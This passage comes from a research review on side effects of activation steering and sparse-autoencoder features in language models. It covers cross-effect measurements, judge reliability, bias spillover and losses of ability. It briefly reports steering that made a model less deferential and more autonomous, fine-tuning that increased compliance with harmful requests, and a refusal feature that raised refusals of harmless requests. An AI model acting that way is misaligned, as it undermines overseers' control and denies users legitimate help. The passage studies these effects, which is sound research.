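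### Steering vectors that mix concepts

If the prompts used to build a difference-of-means vector v differed in two concepts, with directions w₁ and w₂, then v is roughly w₁ + cw₂, and steering with it changes everything that depends on either concept. This too resembles spurious pleiotropy. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation, in which an age direction built from text prompts that contrast a young woman with an old man also changes the gender of the people in the images.

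Contrasting prompts for language models can easily differ in more than the intended trait. One formality contrast in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request to text a friend about the quarter. The two also differ in medium and audience, and probably in length.

A mixed vector can look like a complete success. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, asked a small Llama model whether a statement followed from a premise or contradicted it. The model almost always answered "entailment", even when the premise was that Alice is married to Bob and the statement was that Alice is married to Alice. They built a vector by subtracting the model's average activation on failures from its average activation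 on successes, and applied it only to the types of problem that the model got wrong. Accuracy rose to 100%, but the correct answer to those problems was always "contradiction", so the vector could have encoded that answer instead of the reasoning. When Yuan and Vlachos applied it to problems the model already solved, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%.

Matching the prompts more closely should help. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) steered from "treasury" to "bank" using lists of clues that shared some words, such as "money" and "finance", and differed in others, such as "bonds" and "teller". They measured damage by the rise in *perplexity*, which is higher when text is less predictable. Across 15 target words, their vectors raised perplexity on unrelated prompts in Llama-3.1-8B by an average of 0.08, compared with 1.42 for vectors of the same length made by subtracting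 the words' input embeddings. The methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from matching.

### Strengths outside the normal range

The linear account holds for small steps, but steering often takes large ones. Transformers rescale the residual stream to a roughly standard length before each block reads it. If αv is at a right angle to h and just as long, their sum is √2 times as long as h, so rescaling shrinks every reading of the original activation by 29%. The readings shrink by 68% if αv is three times as long as h, but by only 0.5% if it is a tenth as long. This side effect is a form of direct pleiotropy that appears only with large steps, even when v overlaps with no other feature's direction.

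Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured how large effective steering can be. They used *function vectors*, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. One vector made a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense, and another made a Llama model translate English into Spanish. They compared each vector's length with the typical change in activation when the examples in the prompt went from shuffled to correct. The vector was 77 times as long as that change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the length of that change, the vectors had almost no effect. Shih and colleagues had picked settings in which steering worked well, so these ratios may not be typical.

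They also steered with vectors of the same length in other directions. In Llama, only the intended task's vector had much effect. In Qwen, three other directions, taken from the model's activations or another task's vector, improved the answers slightly more than the intended task's vector did, although a random direction helped much less. At that strength, success on the intended task was poor evidence that the vector represented that task.

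Large steps can also push an activation from one stable region into another. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, call these regions basins and describe how later layers pull an activation back after a small disturbance. When they steered Llama 3.1 from English into Chinese, setting the strength for each token so that its activation landed in the Chinese basin worked better than the best fixed strength. On text unlike the tuning data, it raised the share of Chinese tokens from 74.8% to 77.9%. A fixed strength is evidently too weak for some tokens or too strong for others, though correcting this helped only slightly.

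### Generated text that feeds back

In *mediated* pleiotropy, steering changes the text, and the changed text then affects other behaviours. A language model takes its own output as input, so a change in one word can affect everything after it. If steering makes the first sentence curt, the rest of the answer may become less helpful because curt openings usually precede unhelpful answers.

Finlayson and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and applied a refusal steering vector at only the first token position of its response. The model refused to answer, and its activations at later, unsteered positions also fell in the refusal basin.

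Shih and colleagues found a similar effect in a more controlled setting. They trained a model to track a hidden state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. Then they changed the model's internal representation of one written state without changing the written token. In one version of the task, the next state followed the edited value 91% of the time. When the model continued on its own, each of the next three states followed from the edit in about 86% of cases. A single edit can therefore keep affecting what the model writes without further steering.

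### Telling the causes apart

Each cause predicts a different result in at least one experiment.

| Cause | Experiment | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping directions | Add the vector, then reset the neighbouring feature's reading at the same layer | The side effect disappears and the intended effect remains |
| Several circuits reading one feature | Give one later circuit at a time the unsteered activation | Different circuits turn out to carry the intended effect and the side effect |
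| A vector that mixes concepts | Rebuild the vector from prompts that balance the suspected second concept | The side effect shrinks and the intended effect remains |
| Strength outside the normal range | Lower the strength until activations are back in their usual range | The side effect shrinks much faster than the intended effect |
| Text feeding back | Steer the model while it reads a fixed text written without steering | The side effect on its next-token predictions disappears |

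Overlap and multiple circuits are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because in the linear account both are a non-zero dot product. They differ in whether the second circuit uses the feature on ordinary text. If removing the feature at its natural strength changes both behaviours, the model probably uses it for both. If the second behaviour changes only when someone adds a large multiple of the feature, overlap or excessive strength is more likely. Resetting a neighbouring feature also requires knowing its direction, which an incomplete dictionary may not contain.

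*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports vectors for five traits, all of which mainly made the model more autonomous and less deferential. The vectors for persistence and for judging risk each changed autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations, but changed their own traits by only 0.52 and 0.40. The prompts for all five traits may also have differed in autonomy, or the model may have one feature for agency that several behaviours depend on. Rebuilding the persistence vector from prompts matched for autonomy would help distinguish these explanations. If the new vector still changed persistence but no longer changed autonomy, the old one was a mixture of the two. If it changed neither, the model may have no separate direction for persistence to steer.

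## How many other behaviours change when one is steered?

In three small language models, steering one behaviour changed on average between a third and a half of the other behaviours on a list of 67. That result depends on how strong the steering was, which prompts the models answered and how small a change the researchers could detect, and changing any one of these could have produced a very different count.

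### What a fair measurement needs

Steering has to stay below the strength at which text degenerates and every behaviour changes. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. The intended behaviour typically peaked at a low or moderate steering strength and then faded, while the coherence and relevance of the answers fell throughout.

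The prompts also have to give the other behaviours a chance to appear. Steering for brevity might make a model more willing to help with a cyberattack, but cooking questions would not reveal it. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests and, separately, to hallucinate less. The models largely kept their fluency, unrelated abilities and the behaviours most closely related to the one being steered. But when the prompts differed from the usual kind, steering consistently failed to preserve those closely related behaviours.

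A side effect can look like success when the test prompts are one-sided. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered two models to stop agreeing with users who were wrong, then also tested them with users who were right. In three of four tests, steering raised the model's score for the correct answer when the user was wrong and lowered it when the user was right. The vector seems to have made the model oppose the user regardless of whether the user was correct.

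Steering with random vectors shows how much of a change comes from disturbing the model at all. Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so Luo and colleagues adjusted the strength of each random vector until it shifted next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the real one did. In Qwen3-14B, the random vectors then had 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average. This was for one behaviour at one layer, but it shows that the effect of random vectors isn't always close to zero.

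Testing thousands of pairs of behaviours will make some look connected by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, 3,432 tests would give about 172 false positives if steering had no side effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and treats the first k results as significant.

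Most studies of steering use another language model to score the answers, and researchers need to check its scores against human ratings. Luo and colleagues had set a minimum of 0.80 for their judge model's agreement with three human raters, on a measure where 1 is perfect, but the agreement was 0.562.

### A scan of 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues' study is the nearest thing to a phenome-wide scan for steering. It covers 67 behaviours in general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. Earlier benchmarks were narrower. *SteeringSafety* (2025), for example, measures how steering one safety behaviour affects others, across nine aspects of safety.

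Ong and colleagues built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts, and kept it only if it reliably moved that behaviour in the intended direction. They still measured the behaviours that had no working vector. For each vector, they then found the widest range of strengths, in both directions, that kept every sampled answer from becoming too repetitive and from rising more than 20% in perplexity under the unsteered model.

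Within that range they chose five evenly spaced strengths and generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at each strength. The prompts came in six sets of 16, which included ambiguous requests ("Book me a flight"), broken code, angry complaints and borderline-harmful questions. This produced about 128,000 answers per model.

A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. Ong and colleagues took the average rating weighted by the judge's own probabilities, so a judge that put 70% on a 3 and 30% on a 4 gave a score of 3.3. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the score of behaviour j against the strength of vector i. If Mᵢⱼ is the average slope over all prompts and wᵢ is the width of the vector's range of strengths, then the effect of steering i on j is

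Δᵢⱼ = wᵢMᵢⱼ

These numbers form a *cross-effect matrix*, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Δᵢⱼ covers the range from steering against a behaviour to steering for it, so the change from the unsteered model to either end is about half of Δᵢⱼ.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working steering vectors | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
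| Significant side effects | 1,124 (33%) | 1,676 (49%) | 1,562 (50%) |
| Average number per steered behaviour | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share larger than half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

Most side effects are therefore small, but some are larger. On Gemma-3-4B, steering for clear explanations of policy raised initiative (offering suggestions the user did not ask for) by 1.09 points. The number of side effects also depended on which behaviour was steered. Steering initiative on the same model affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected only 9.

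The results are fairly reproducible. When Ong and colleagues rebuilt the matrix separately from each half of the prompts, the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.73 to 0.86, and the signs of the 100 largest effects almost always agreed. After correction for multiple tests, about 5% of the significant effects may be false positives, or roughly 56 of the 1,124 on Gemma-3-4B.

The random-direction control is less thorough. The figure of about 0.007 points for random vectors comes from six combinations with one random seed, although Ong and colleagues used 7.5 times the usual strength. A better control probably wouldn't close the wide gap between 0.007 and 0.20, but it might show that some of the weaker effects come from general disturbance.

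The ranges of strength differed too much for the table to show that Qwen2.5-7B's behaviours are more entangled than Gemma-3-4B's. The vectors added to Gemma-3-4B were at most 6% as long as a typical activation, while those added to Qwen2.5-7B were 30% to 80% as long. At 80%, a vector at a right angle to the activation would shrink every other reading by about 22% when the model rescales the residual stream. But strength can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-3-12B, steered with vectors at most 10% as long as a typical activation, had nearly as many side effects as Qwen2.5-7B.

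### The main pattern

Many of these side effects are versions of the same change. Suppose we replace the whole matrix with the approximation

Δᵢⱼ ≈ aᵢbⱼ

which uses one number for each steered behaviour and one for each measured behaviour. In all three models, the best approximation of this kind accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. The bⱼ are positive for initiative, giving examples and building up an explanation from its prerequisites, and negative for punchy copy and minimal answers. So aᵢ is roughly how much a vector makes the model elaborate, and bⱼ is how strongly a behaviour's score responds to elaboration.

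We can also ask how many patterns the matrix contains in total. If the separate patterns have strengths σ₁, σ₂, and so on (the matrix's singular values), the *participation ratio* is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)² / (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …)

This measure equals k when there are k equally strong patterns and is close to 1 when a single pattern dominates. Ong and colleagues put all the measured behaviours on a common scale and got values of 4.6 to 4.9. Shuffled versions of the matrix gave 23 to 26.

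The 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour are far from independent. A model that gives more examples, explains more and volunteers more suggestions may have changed in only one way, which the judge counted as three side effects.

Three checks suggest that the pattern doesn't arise just because the judge gives longer answers higher scores for most behaviours. The strongest pattern in scores of unsteered answers accounted for only 9–10% of the variance. A model in which steering affects behaviours only through length explained 11–19% of the matrix. When Ong and colleagues removed the judge's usual response to length from every score, the main pattern's share rose from 56–65% to 71–76%. Steering seems to change how much the model elaborates in ways that a word count doesn't capture.

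Other patterns contributed more than elaboration to between 43% and 50% of the significant side effects. The safety behaviours responded strongly to elaboration in Qwen2.5-7B but relatively little in the two Gemma models, so someone steering a Gemma model couldn't rule out a change in safety just by checking that the answers hadn't become longer or more detailed.

### Why similarity scores fail

One shortcut is to predict the effects of steering from the cosine similarity between steering vectors instead of testing them. A high similarity means that the vectors for A and B point in nearly the same direction, so steering A might be expected to raise B. Because cosine similarity is symmetric, it gives the same prediction for the effect of A on B as for the effect of B on A.

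Side effects often aren't symmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering for thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering for disclosure of uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps a thorough answer includes its caveats, while an answer full of doubts covers fewer points. The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs, or 39, 95 and 53 pairs on the three models. A stricter test, which required both effects in a pair to hold up, confirmed 174 of the 182 pairs with enough data.

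Suppose that steering A changes B by +0.4 points and steering B changes A by −0.3. A symmetric score has to make one prediction for both. The best compromise is +0.05, which misses each effect by 0.35 and gets one of the signs wrong. In general, any square matrix M is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part,

M = (M + Mᵀ)/2 + (M − Mᵀ)/2

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. A symmetric score can at best reproduce the first part. Choosing a cleverer formula doesn't help, as long as it gives the same answer when we swap the two vectors.

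In practice, similarity scores do much worse than this limit would allow. Raw cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in effects on behaviours held out from the fit, and the best of several variants explained 23%. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not correlate positively with its measured effect on refusal, so a low similarity is poor evidence that a vector leaves refusal unchanged.

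Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found much the same with seven behaviours in four models. Across 1,176 measurements of how steering one behaviour affected another, cosine similarity had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect. When Raj compared absolute values, the correlation was 0.04. Similarity is therefore a weak guide to the direction of a side effect and almost no guide to its size. Ong and colleagues' forecasting method avoids the symmetry problem by representing steered and measured behaviours differently.

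### How far to trust the counts

The scan is limited as evidence of pleiotropy mainly because every vector was a difference of means. The 36 side effects of steering initiative may therefore come from several features with narrower effects. The models also have only 4 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones might separate behaviours better or worse.

The scores are another weak point. A second judge from a different model family, Qwen-3.6-27B, agreed closely with the first, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on the answers both scored, but agreement with human ratings was weaker. One of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 headline behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, starting from ratings that a language model had drafted. The rank correlation between these ratings and the judge's scores reached the required 0.70 for only four behaviours: detecting harmful intent, empathy,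 simplicity for beginners and the use of analogies.

Initiative and giving examples, which appear in most of the strongest side effects, were not among those four. Two language models can give matching scores because they make the same error about a behaviour. But if the judge's "initiative" score tracks something else, steering still changed that other thing, so the finding that steering has many side effects is more reliable than the label on any one of them.

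Specificity compares the side effects of steering with its intended effect, so a count of changed behaviours doesn't measure it either. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of specificity in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*. A judge sees a steered and an unsteered answer and picks the one that puts more emphasis on a given value, such as social justice. The *net steering effect* is the steered answer's win rate on the intended value minus its average win rate on the other values.

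Pan and colleagues steered a small Llama model among four values in questions about climate change. The best result before any correction was a net effect of 5.9 percentage points, with the steered answer winning 55.2% of the time on the intended value and 49.4% on the others, where 50% means no change. The intended effect was weak, and the other values didn't move on average, although opposite changes could have cancelled out. Pan and colleagues interpret the low net effect as a sign that steering strengthens all the values almost equally, which these figures don't seem to support. A low net effect can come from unspecific steering or from steering that hardly works, so the two percentages need to be reported separately.

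### Losses of general ability

Ong and colleagues' method misses effects that are the same in both steering directions. If steering for a behaviour and steering against it both lower some score by half a point, the fitted line is flat. They found that straight lines fitted the significant effects reasonably well, but an effect with a flat line would rarely have been significant. Damage to general ability could easily follow this pattern, because steering in either direction may cause similar damage.

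Raj measured such damage directly in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, steering each towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and accepting correction, for a total of 56 settings. For each setting, Raj looked for the strength that had the largest intended effect while keeping losses on three benchmarks (general knowledge, science questions and common sense) within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. A strength met the budget only if the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval for the loss was within the limit on all three benchmarks. Raj then fixed the strength and repeated the tests on new questions.

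| Permitted loss | Settings with a usable strength | Of these, passed both tests on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Over the 109 distinct combinations of vector and strength, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.5 percentage points on the data used for selection and 12.4 on new data. Under the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the intended behaviour, so nearly all the failures came from the ability tests. Ability may not have fallen by more than a point in each case, though. Raj acknowledges that with 1,200 to 1,500 questions per benchmark, chance alone can push the pessimistic estimate over such a tight limit.

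Steering did more damage to abilities the budget did not cover. At the strengths chosen for the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 percentage points on average. The test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 settings, so the average is more informative than any single result. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.6%. Protecting three benchmarks evidently did not protect everything else, and geneticists face the same problem when they choose a short list of traits to measure.

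Raj also compared the steering vectors with random ones that disturbed the model just as much on unrelated prompts. On average, the random vectors had almost no effect on the intended behaviours, which seems to conflict with Luo and colleagues' 26.5%. But Raj averaged over steering in both directions. If random disturbance always made a model less sycophantic, it would count as a gain when steering against sycophancy and a loss when steering for it, and the two would partly cancel.

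In the main tests, models chose between two answers. The vectors were less reliable when models wrote freely. On a scale from 0 to 4, a judge scored sycophancy at 1.35 when Raj steered against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when Raj steered for it. The hallucination score rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 when Raj steered in either direction, so a straight line fitted to those three scores would be flat. Raj did not check this judge against human ratings.

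Bas and Novak covered more intended behaviours, 50 in all, but they measured only the intended behaviour, coherence and relevance, so their results can't show how steering one behaviour affects another. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, steered responses averaged 44.0 out of 100 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence. Two models that were prompted instead averaged 78.6 and 82.4 for relevance and about 88 for coherence. The steered averages seem to include strengths well past the peak, so they probably overstate the damage at a sensible strength.

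How well steering worked also depended on the type of behaviour. For the same model, steering matched prompting on personality traits (average scores of 90.8 and 87.9) but did much worse at imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change the manner of an answer more easily than it can supply facts. They also found that the gap between the positive and negative examples used to build a vector did not meaningfully correlate with how well the vector worked (r = −0.045).

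### Do other methods have fewer side effects?

Prompting appears to do at least as well as steering. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, no activation steering method achieved a stronger intended effect than the best prompting method without causing larger side effects overall. Steering's advantage was that one could keep increasing its strength.

Prompting and training also have side effects. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, strengthened 24 traits in three models using system prompts, worked examples, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and measured how each change affected all the other traits. On average, the other traits moved about a quarter as much as the intended one, and the ratio was similar for all four methods. We can't compare this directly with the steering results, because the study used different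 traits and removed test questions that overlapped with other traits. Removing them should have made the side effects look smaller, but some were still large and unwelcome. For example, fine-tuning models to be more cooperative also made them more likely to comply with harmful requests.

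## Are sparse autoencoder features more specific than other steering directions?

No study so far shows that sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are more specific than other steering directions. Some SAE features steer a model with few visible side effects, while others shift unrelated biases or greatly reduce the model's accuracy. Researchers have hardly begun to compare SAE features with other steering vectors when both produce the intended effect equally strongly.

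There is good reason to expect SAE features to be more specific. If a dictionary entry stands for a single concept, adding it should change that concept and little else, whereas a difference-of-means vector may blend several concepts. In May 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a public demo steered with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) recalls how widely people shared its conversations and tries to reproduce the demo with open models. Like the original transcripts, the shared conversations do not provide measurements of side effects.

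### Spillover between biases

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported such measurements for 29 features related to social bias and political ideology in the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers varied the steering strength from −20 to 20 and first checked general ability on two benchmarks, one of broad knowledge (MMLU) and one of biomedical questions. For all 29 features, accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

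Steering sparse autoencoder features also affected topics outside their labels. Moving a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Moving a feature for anti-abortion views over the same range raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points and the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. The immigration feature changed the anti-immigration share by only 3.9 points.

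The gender feature's side effect was larger than its intended effect, while the abortion feature's intended effect was 2.3 times its side effect on immigration. Anthropic suggests that the concepts behind the features may be correlated. People who oppose abortion often oppose immigration too, so the abortion feature may partly represent conservatism in general, even if it is most active on text about abortion.

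Two features looked much more useful. Steering with "neutrality and impartiality" or "multiple perspectives and balance" tended to lower the bias scores in all nine categories of the benchmark. Raising the second feature from 0 to 5 cut age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without reducing benchmark accuracy. These features are useful for reducing bias in general, but they aren't evidence of specificity, because a feature that lowers nine scores at once is pleiotropic.

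*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) objects that a steered model may keep its accuracy because the feature does very little. That could explain why the immigration feature was harmless, but not why the abortion feature was. The measurements were also noisy, with ten sampled answers per question, and the researchers steered the model both while it processed the question and while it generated the answer.

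The steering experiments did not compare SAE features with difference-of-means vectors. In a small test on the abortion and immigration questions, prompting was about as specific as steering. Spillover between biases is common with other methods too. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four ways of reducing bias, including a prompt, on ten models. Reducing one bias frequently worsened others, sometimes by more than the targeted bias improved.

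A single overall bias score can hide this kind of damage. In the 2025 workshop paper *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues reported that steering against stereotypes worked as expected in pretrained models. In fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype, and aggregate scores concealed the difference. They suspect that fine-tuning concentrates the model's activations in fewer directions, so unrelated behaviours overlap more.

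A bias score can fall even when a model stereotypes just as often as before. Suppose a model gives stereotyped answers 50% of the time, anti-stereotyped answers 30% and irrelevant answers 20%. If the bias score is the stereotyped share of the relevant answers, it is 50/80, or 62.5%. If steering then cuts irrelevant answers to 5% and the model gives anti-stereotyped ones instead, the score falls to 50/95, or 52.6%, although the model still gives stereotyped answers 50% of the time. Reporting the three shares separately would show this, and it makes sense to do so for SAE features and every other kind of steering vector.

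### A refusal feature that lowers test scores

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found a larger loss of general ability. They wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, to refuse harmful requests more often. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer, asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, and noted which features were active while it refused. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. They then clamped candidates to 12 on 250 test questions and kept the feature that raised refusals most reliably.

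They compared it with a system prompt about safety and with *attention steering*, which makes some of the model's attention heads focus on that prompt. The refusal rates below come from one benchmark, Wild Guard.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
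| Attention steering | 91.6% | 56.4% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
| SAE feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| SAE feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

A model that refuses more harmful requests might understandably also refuse more harmless ones. The loss of accuracy is harder to explain, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers. Accuracy fell in every category of MMLU, including mathematics, and the model became much more likely to pick answer C, whatever the question. This looks more like general disturbance than excessive caution.

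In a second experiment, steering with a feature for Western philosophy could lower the benchmark scores even more than steering with the refusal feature did. In one answer, the model credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Evidently, the losses can be explained without safety training. The losses are also not confined to Phi-3 Mini, since steering Llama 3.1 8B towards refusal lowered its MMLU score from 68.0% to 59.1%.

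Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased the share of harmful requests refused by 5 percentage points but lowered the MMLU score by 23 points. Values well below 10 were of little use, because the model's answers mostly began to change only above 10. This feature therefore had a narrow range between no effect and serious damage. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a larger dictionary might contain a finer refusal feature with a wider range.

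The table also allows a comparison at nearly equal intended effect. With the feature clamped to 10, the model refused about as many harmful requests as it did with attention steering, but far fewer harmless ones. It also did slightly better on both ability tests, though worse on a truthfulness benchmark (60.1% against 63.8%). The SAE feature was somewhat more specific than attention steering in this experiment. But attention steering doesn't add a direction to the activations, so we can't conclude from this result whether an SAE feature is more specific than a difference-of-means vector.

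### Comparisons with simpler methods

The largest direct comparison with other steering vectors went against SAEs. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, steered two Gemma-2 models towards 500 concepts at each of four combinations of model and layer. They took the concepts from the labels of public SAE features, and an AI judge rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether the concept appeared (C), whether the answer followed the instruction (I) and whether it was fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

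S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5, and an answer rated zero on any question gets zero. For each method and concept, the researchers used five instructions to choose the best steering strength and five others to test it.

Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. Among the steering vectors, difference-of-means and ReFT-r1 both beat SAE features. ReFT-r1 is a new method that learns one direction per concept from labelled examples.

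This ranking measures usefulness, not specificity. An SAE feature can score low because it ruins the text or because the concept never appears, and the overall score doesn't distinguish between the two. Instruction-following and fluency are only two of the many behaviours steering could change, so a vector that made every answer more sycophantic could still get full marks.

The SAE features were also at a disadvantage because they were chosen only by their labels, while the other methods learned each direction from examples of the concept. Wu and colleagues tried to correct for this by picking the feature that best detected the concept in the same examples. But this still selects a feature by what activates it, which can be a poor guide to its effects. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined features with large coefficients, a common criterion for selecting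 features. These coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the features' steering effects and had the opposite sign in 21% to 50% of cases.

Choosing features by their effects works much better. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three small models and scored 100 features from each with the *AxBench* formula. They then kept a subset of features, using one of two criteria. The first is Arad, Mueller and Belinkov's score for a feature's effect on the output. The second is how much amplifying the feature changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens.

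| Features scored | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting features by confidence at least doubled the average score, so many SAE features are evidently poor steering vectors that lower the average. But even the best average is only 0.4 out of 2. The improvement also comes from discarding features, which doesn't help someone who needs one of the discarded concepts. And the researchers tried several subsets for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which biases the result upward. To overturn the ranking in *AxBench*, someone would have to show that the selected features beat difference-of-means vectors for the *same* concepts.

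Better dictionaries might also help, but it isn't clear that more interpretable ones are better for steering. Wang and colleagues measured an SAE's interpretability by how well a language model could use a feature's description to predict which passages would activate that feature. They then compared how SAEs ranked on interpretability and on steering. Kendall's rank coefficient, the share of SAE pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree, was 0.298. The rankings therefore agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a coefficient of 0.54, and disappeared among those with hundreds of active features per token.

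Wang and colleagues go too far when they add that interpretability stops mattering for the features that steer best. They base this on the coefficient falling to about zero after selection, but this second coefficient relates interpretability to the *percentage improvement* from selection, not to the resulting steering score. An SAE that steers well from the start has less room to improve, so interpretable SAEs could still steer better even if the coefficient is zero.

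### A feature for race in clinical notes

Steering with a feature can have a serious side effect even when its label is accurate. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, searched two Gemma-2 models for SAE features that predicted from a hospital patient's notes whether the patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. In both models, the most predictive feature was active on "Black" and "African-American", as its label implied, but also on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

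The researchers steered the models with this feature while asking them whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Steering with features for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, so the rise didn't come from disturbing the models alone. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race as a reason.

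Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength that gave the most "yes" answers relative to the text's perplexity, so the effects of 51 and 80 points are close to the largest available before the text deteriorates. Weaker steering would have produced smaller effects.

The effect has two possible explanations. The feature may make the model treat the patient as Black and then apply a stereotype, which would be mediated pleiotropy. Or the feature may itself partly represent violence and prison, in which case steering adds those ideas directly. Writing the patient's race into the note and asking the same question would help distinguish these explanations. Ahsan and Wallace did this for other medical questions, where it shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" by at most the equivalent of going from 50% to about 62%. If stated race has a similarly modest effect on predicted belligerence, then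 the feature does more than make the model treat the patient as Black.

The opposite intervention, ablation, had mixed results. When the models invented patients with a history of cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. Ablating the race feature reduced this to 46%, and a prompt warning against stereotypes reduced it to 64%. But when the models assessed real patient notes, ablating all the race-related features the researchers could find (seven in one model, nine in the other) changed the relevant scores by less than 3%. It slightly narrowed the gap between Black and white patients in two of five tests, while prompting narrowed it in four and overcorrected in the fifth.

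Ablation may do so little because information about race is spread over many features in realistic cases. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) suggests something similar about credit decisions. Steering experiments indicated that race influenced the model's decisions, yet the researchers found no race-related features when they applied SAEs to four of its layers. Adding a feature can have unwanted side effects even when the feature captures too little of a concept for ablation to remove it. Ablating such a feature will look very specific because it changes almost nothing, even the behaviour it was meant to change.

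### Features that steer cleanly

Some features come close to the original hope, and those for output language are among the best examples. In *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) searched three models for features that were much more active in one language than in five others. They then asked the models to translate English sentences without naming the target language. Steering with the best feature for each language produced the intended language in 92% of outputs, compared with about 25% for steering with individual neurons that respond to that language.

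Translation quality is harder to judge. The usual measure, BLEU, scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. For German in Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 37.6 with a prompt, 18.3 with the SAE feature and 13.9 with the neurons. The gap between feature and prompt exaggerates how much steering harmed the translation, because the steered models mostly translated correctly and then kept writing nonsense, which is a separate side effect.

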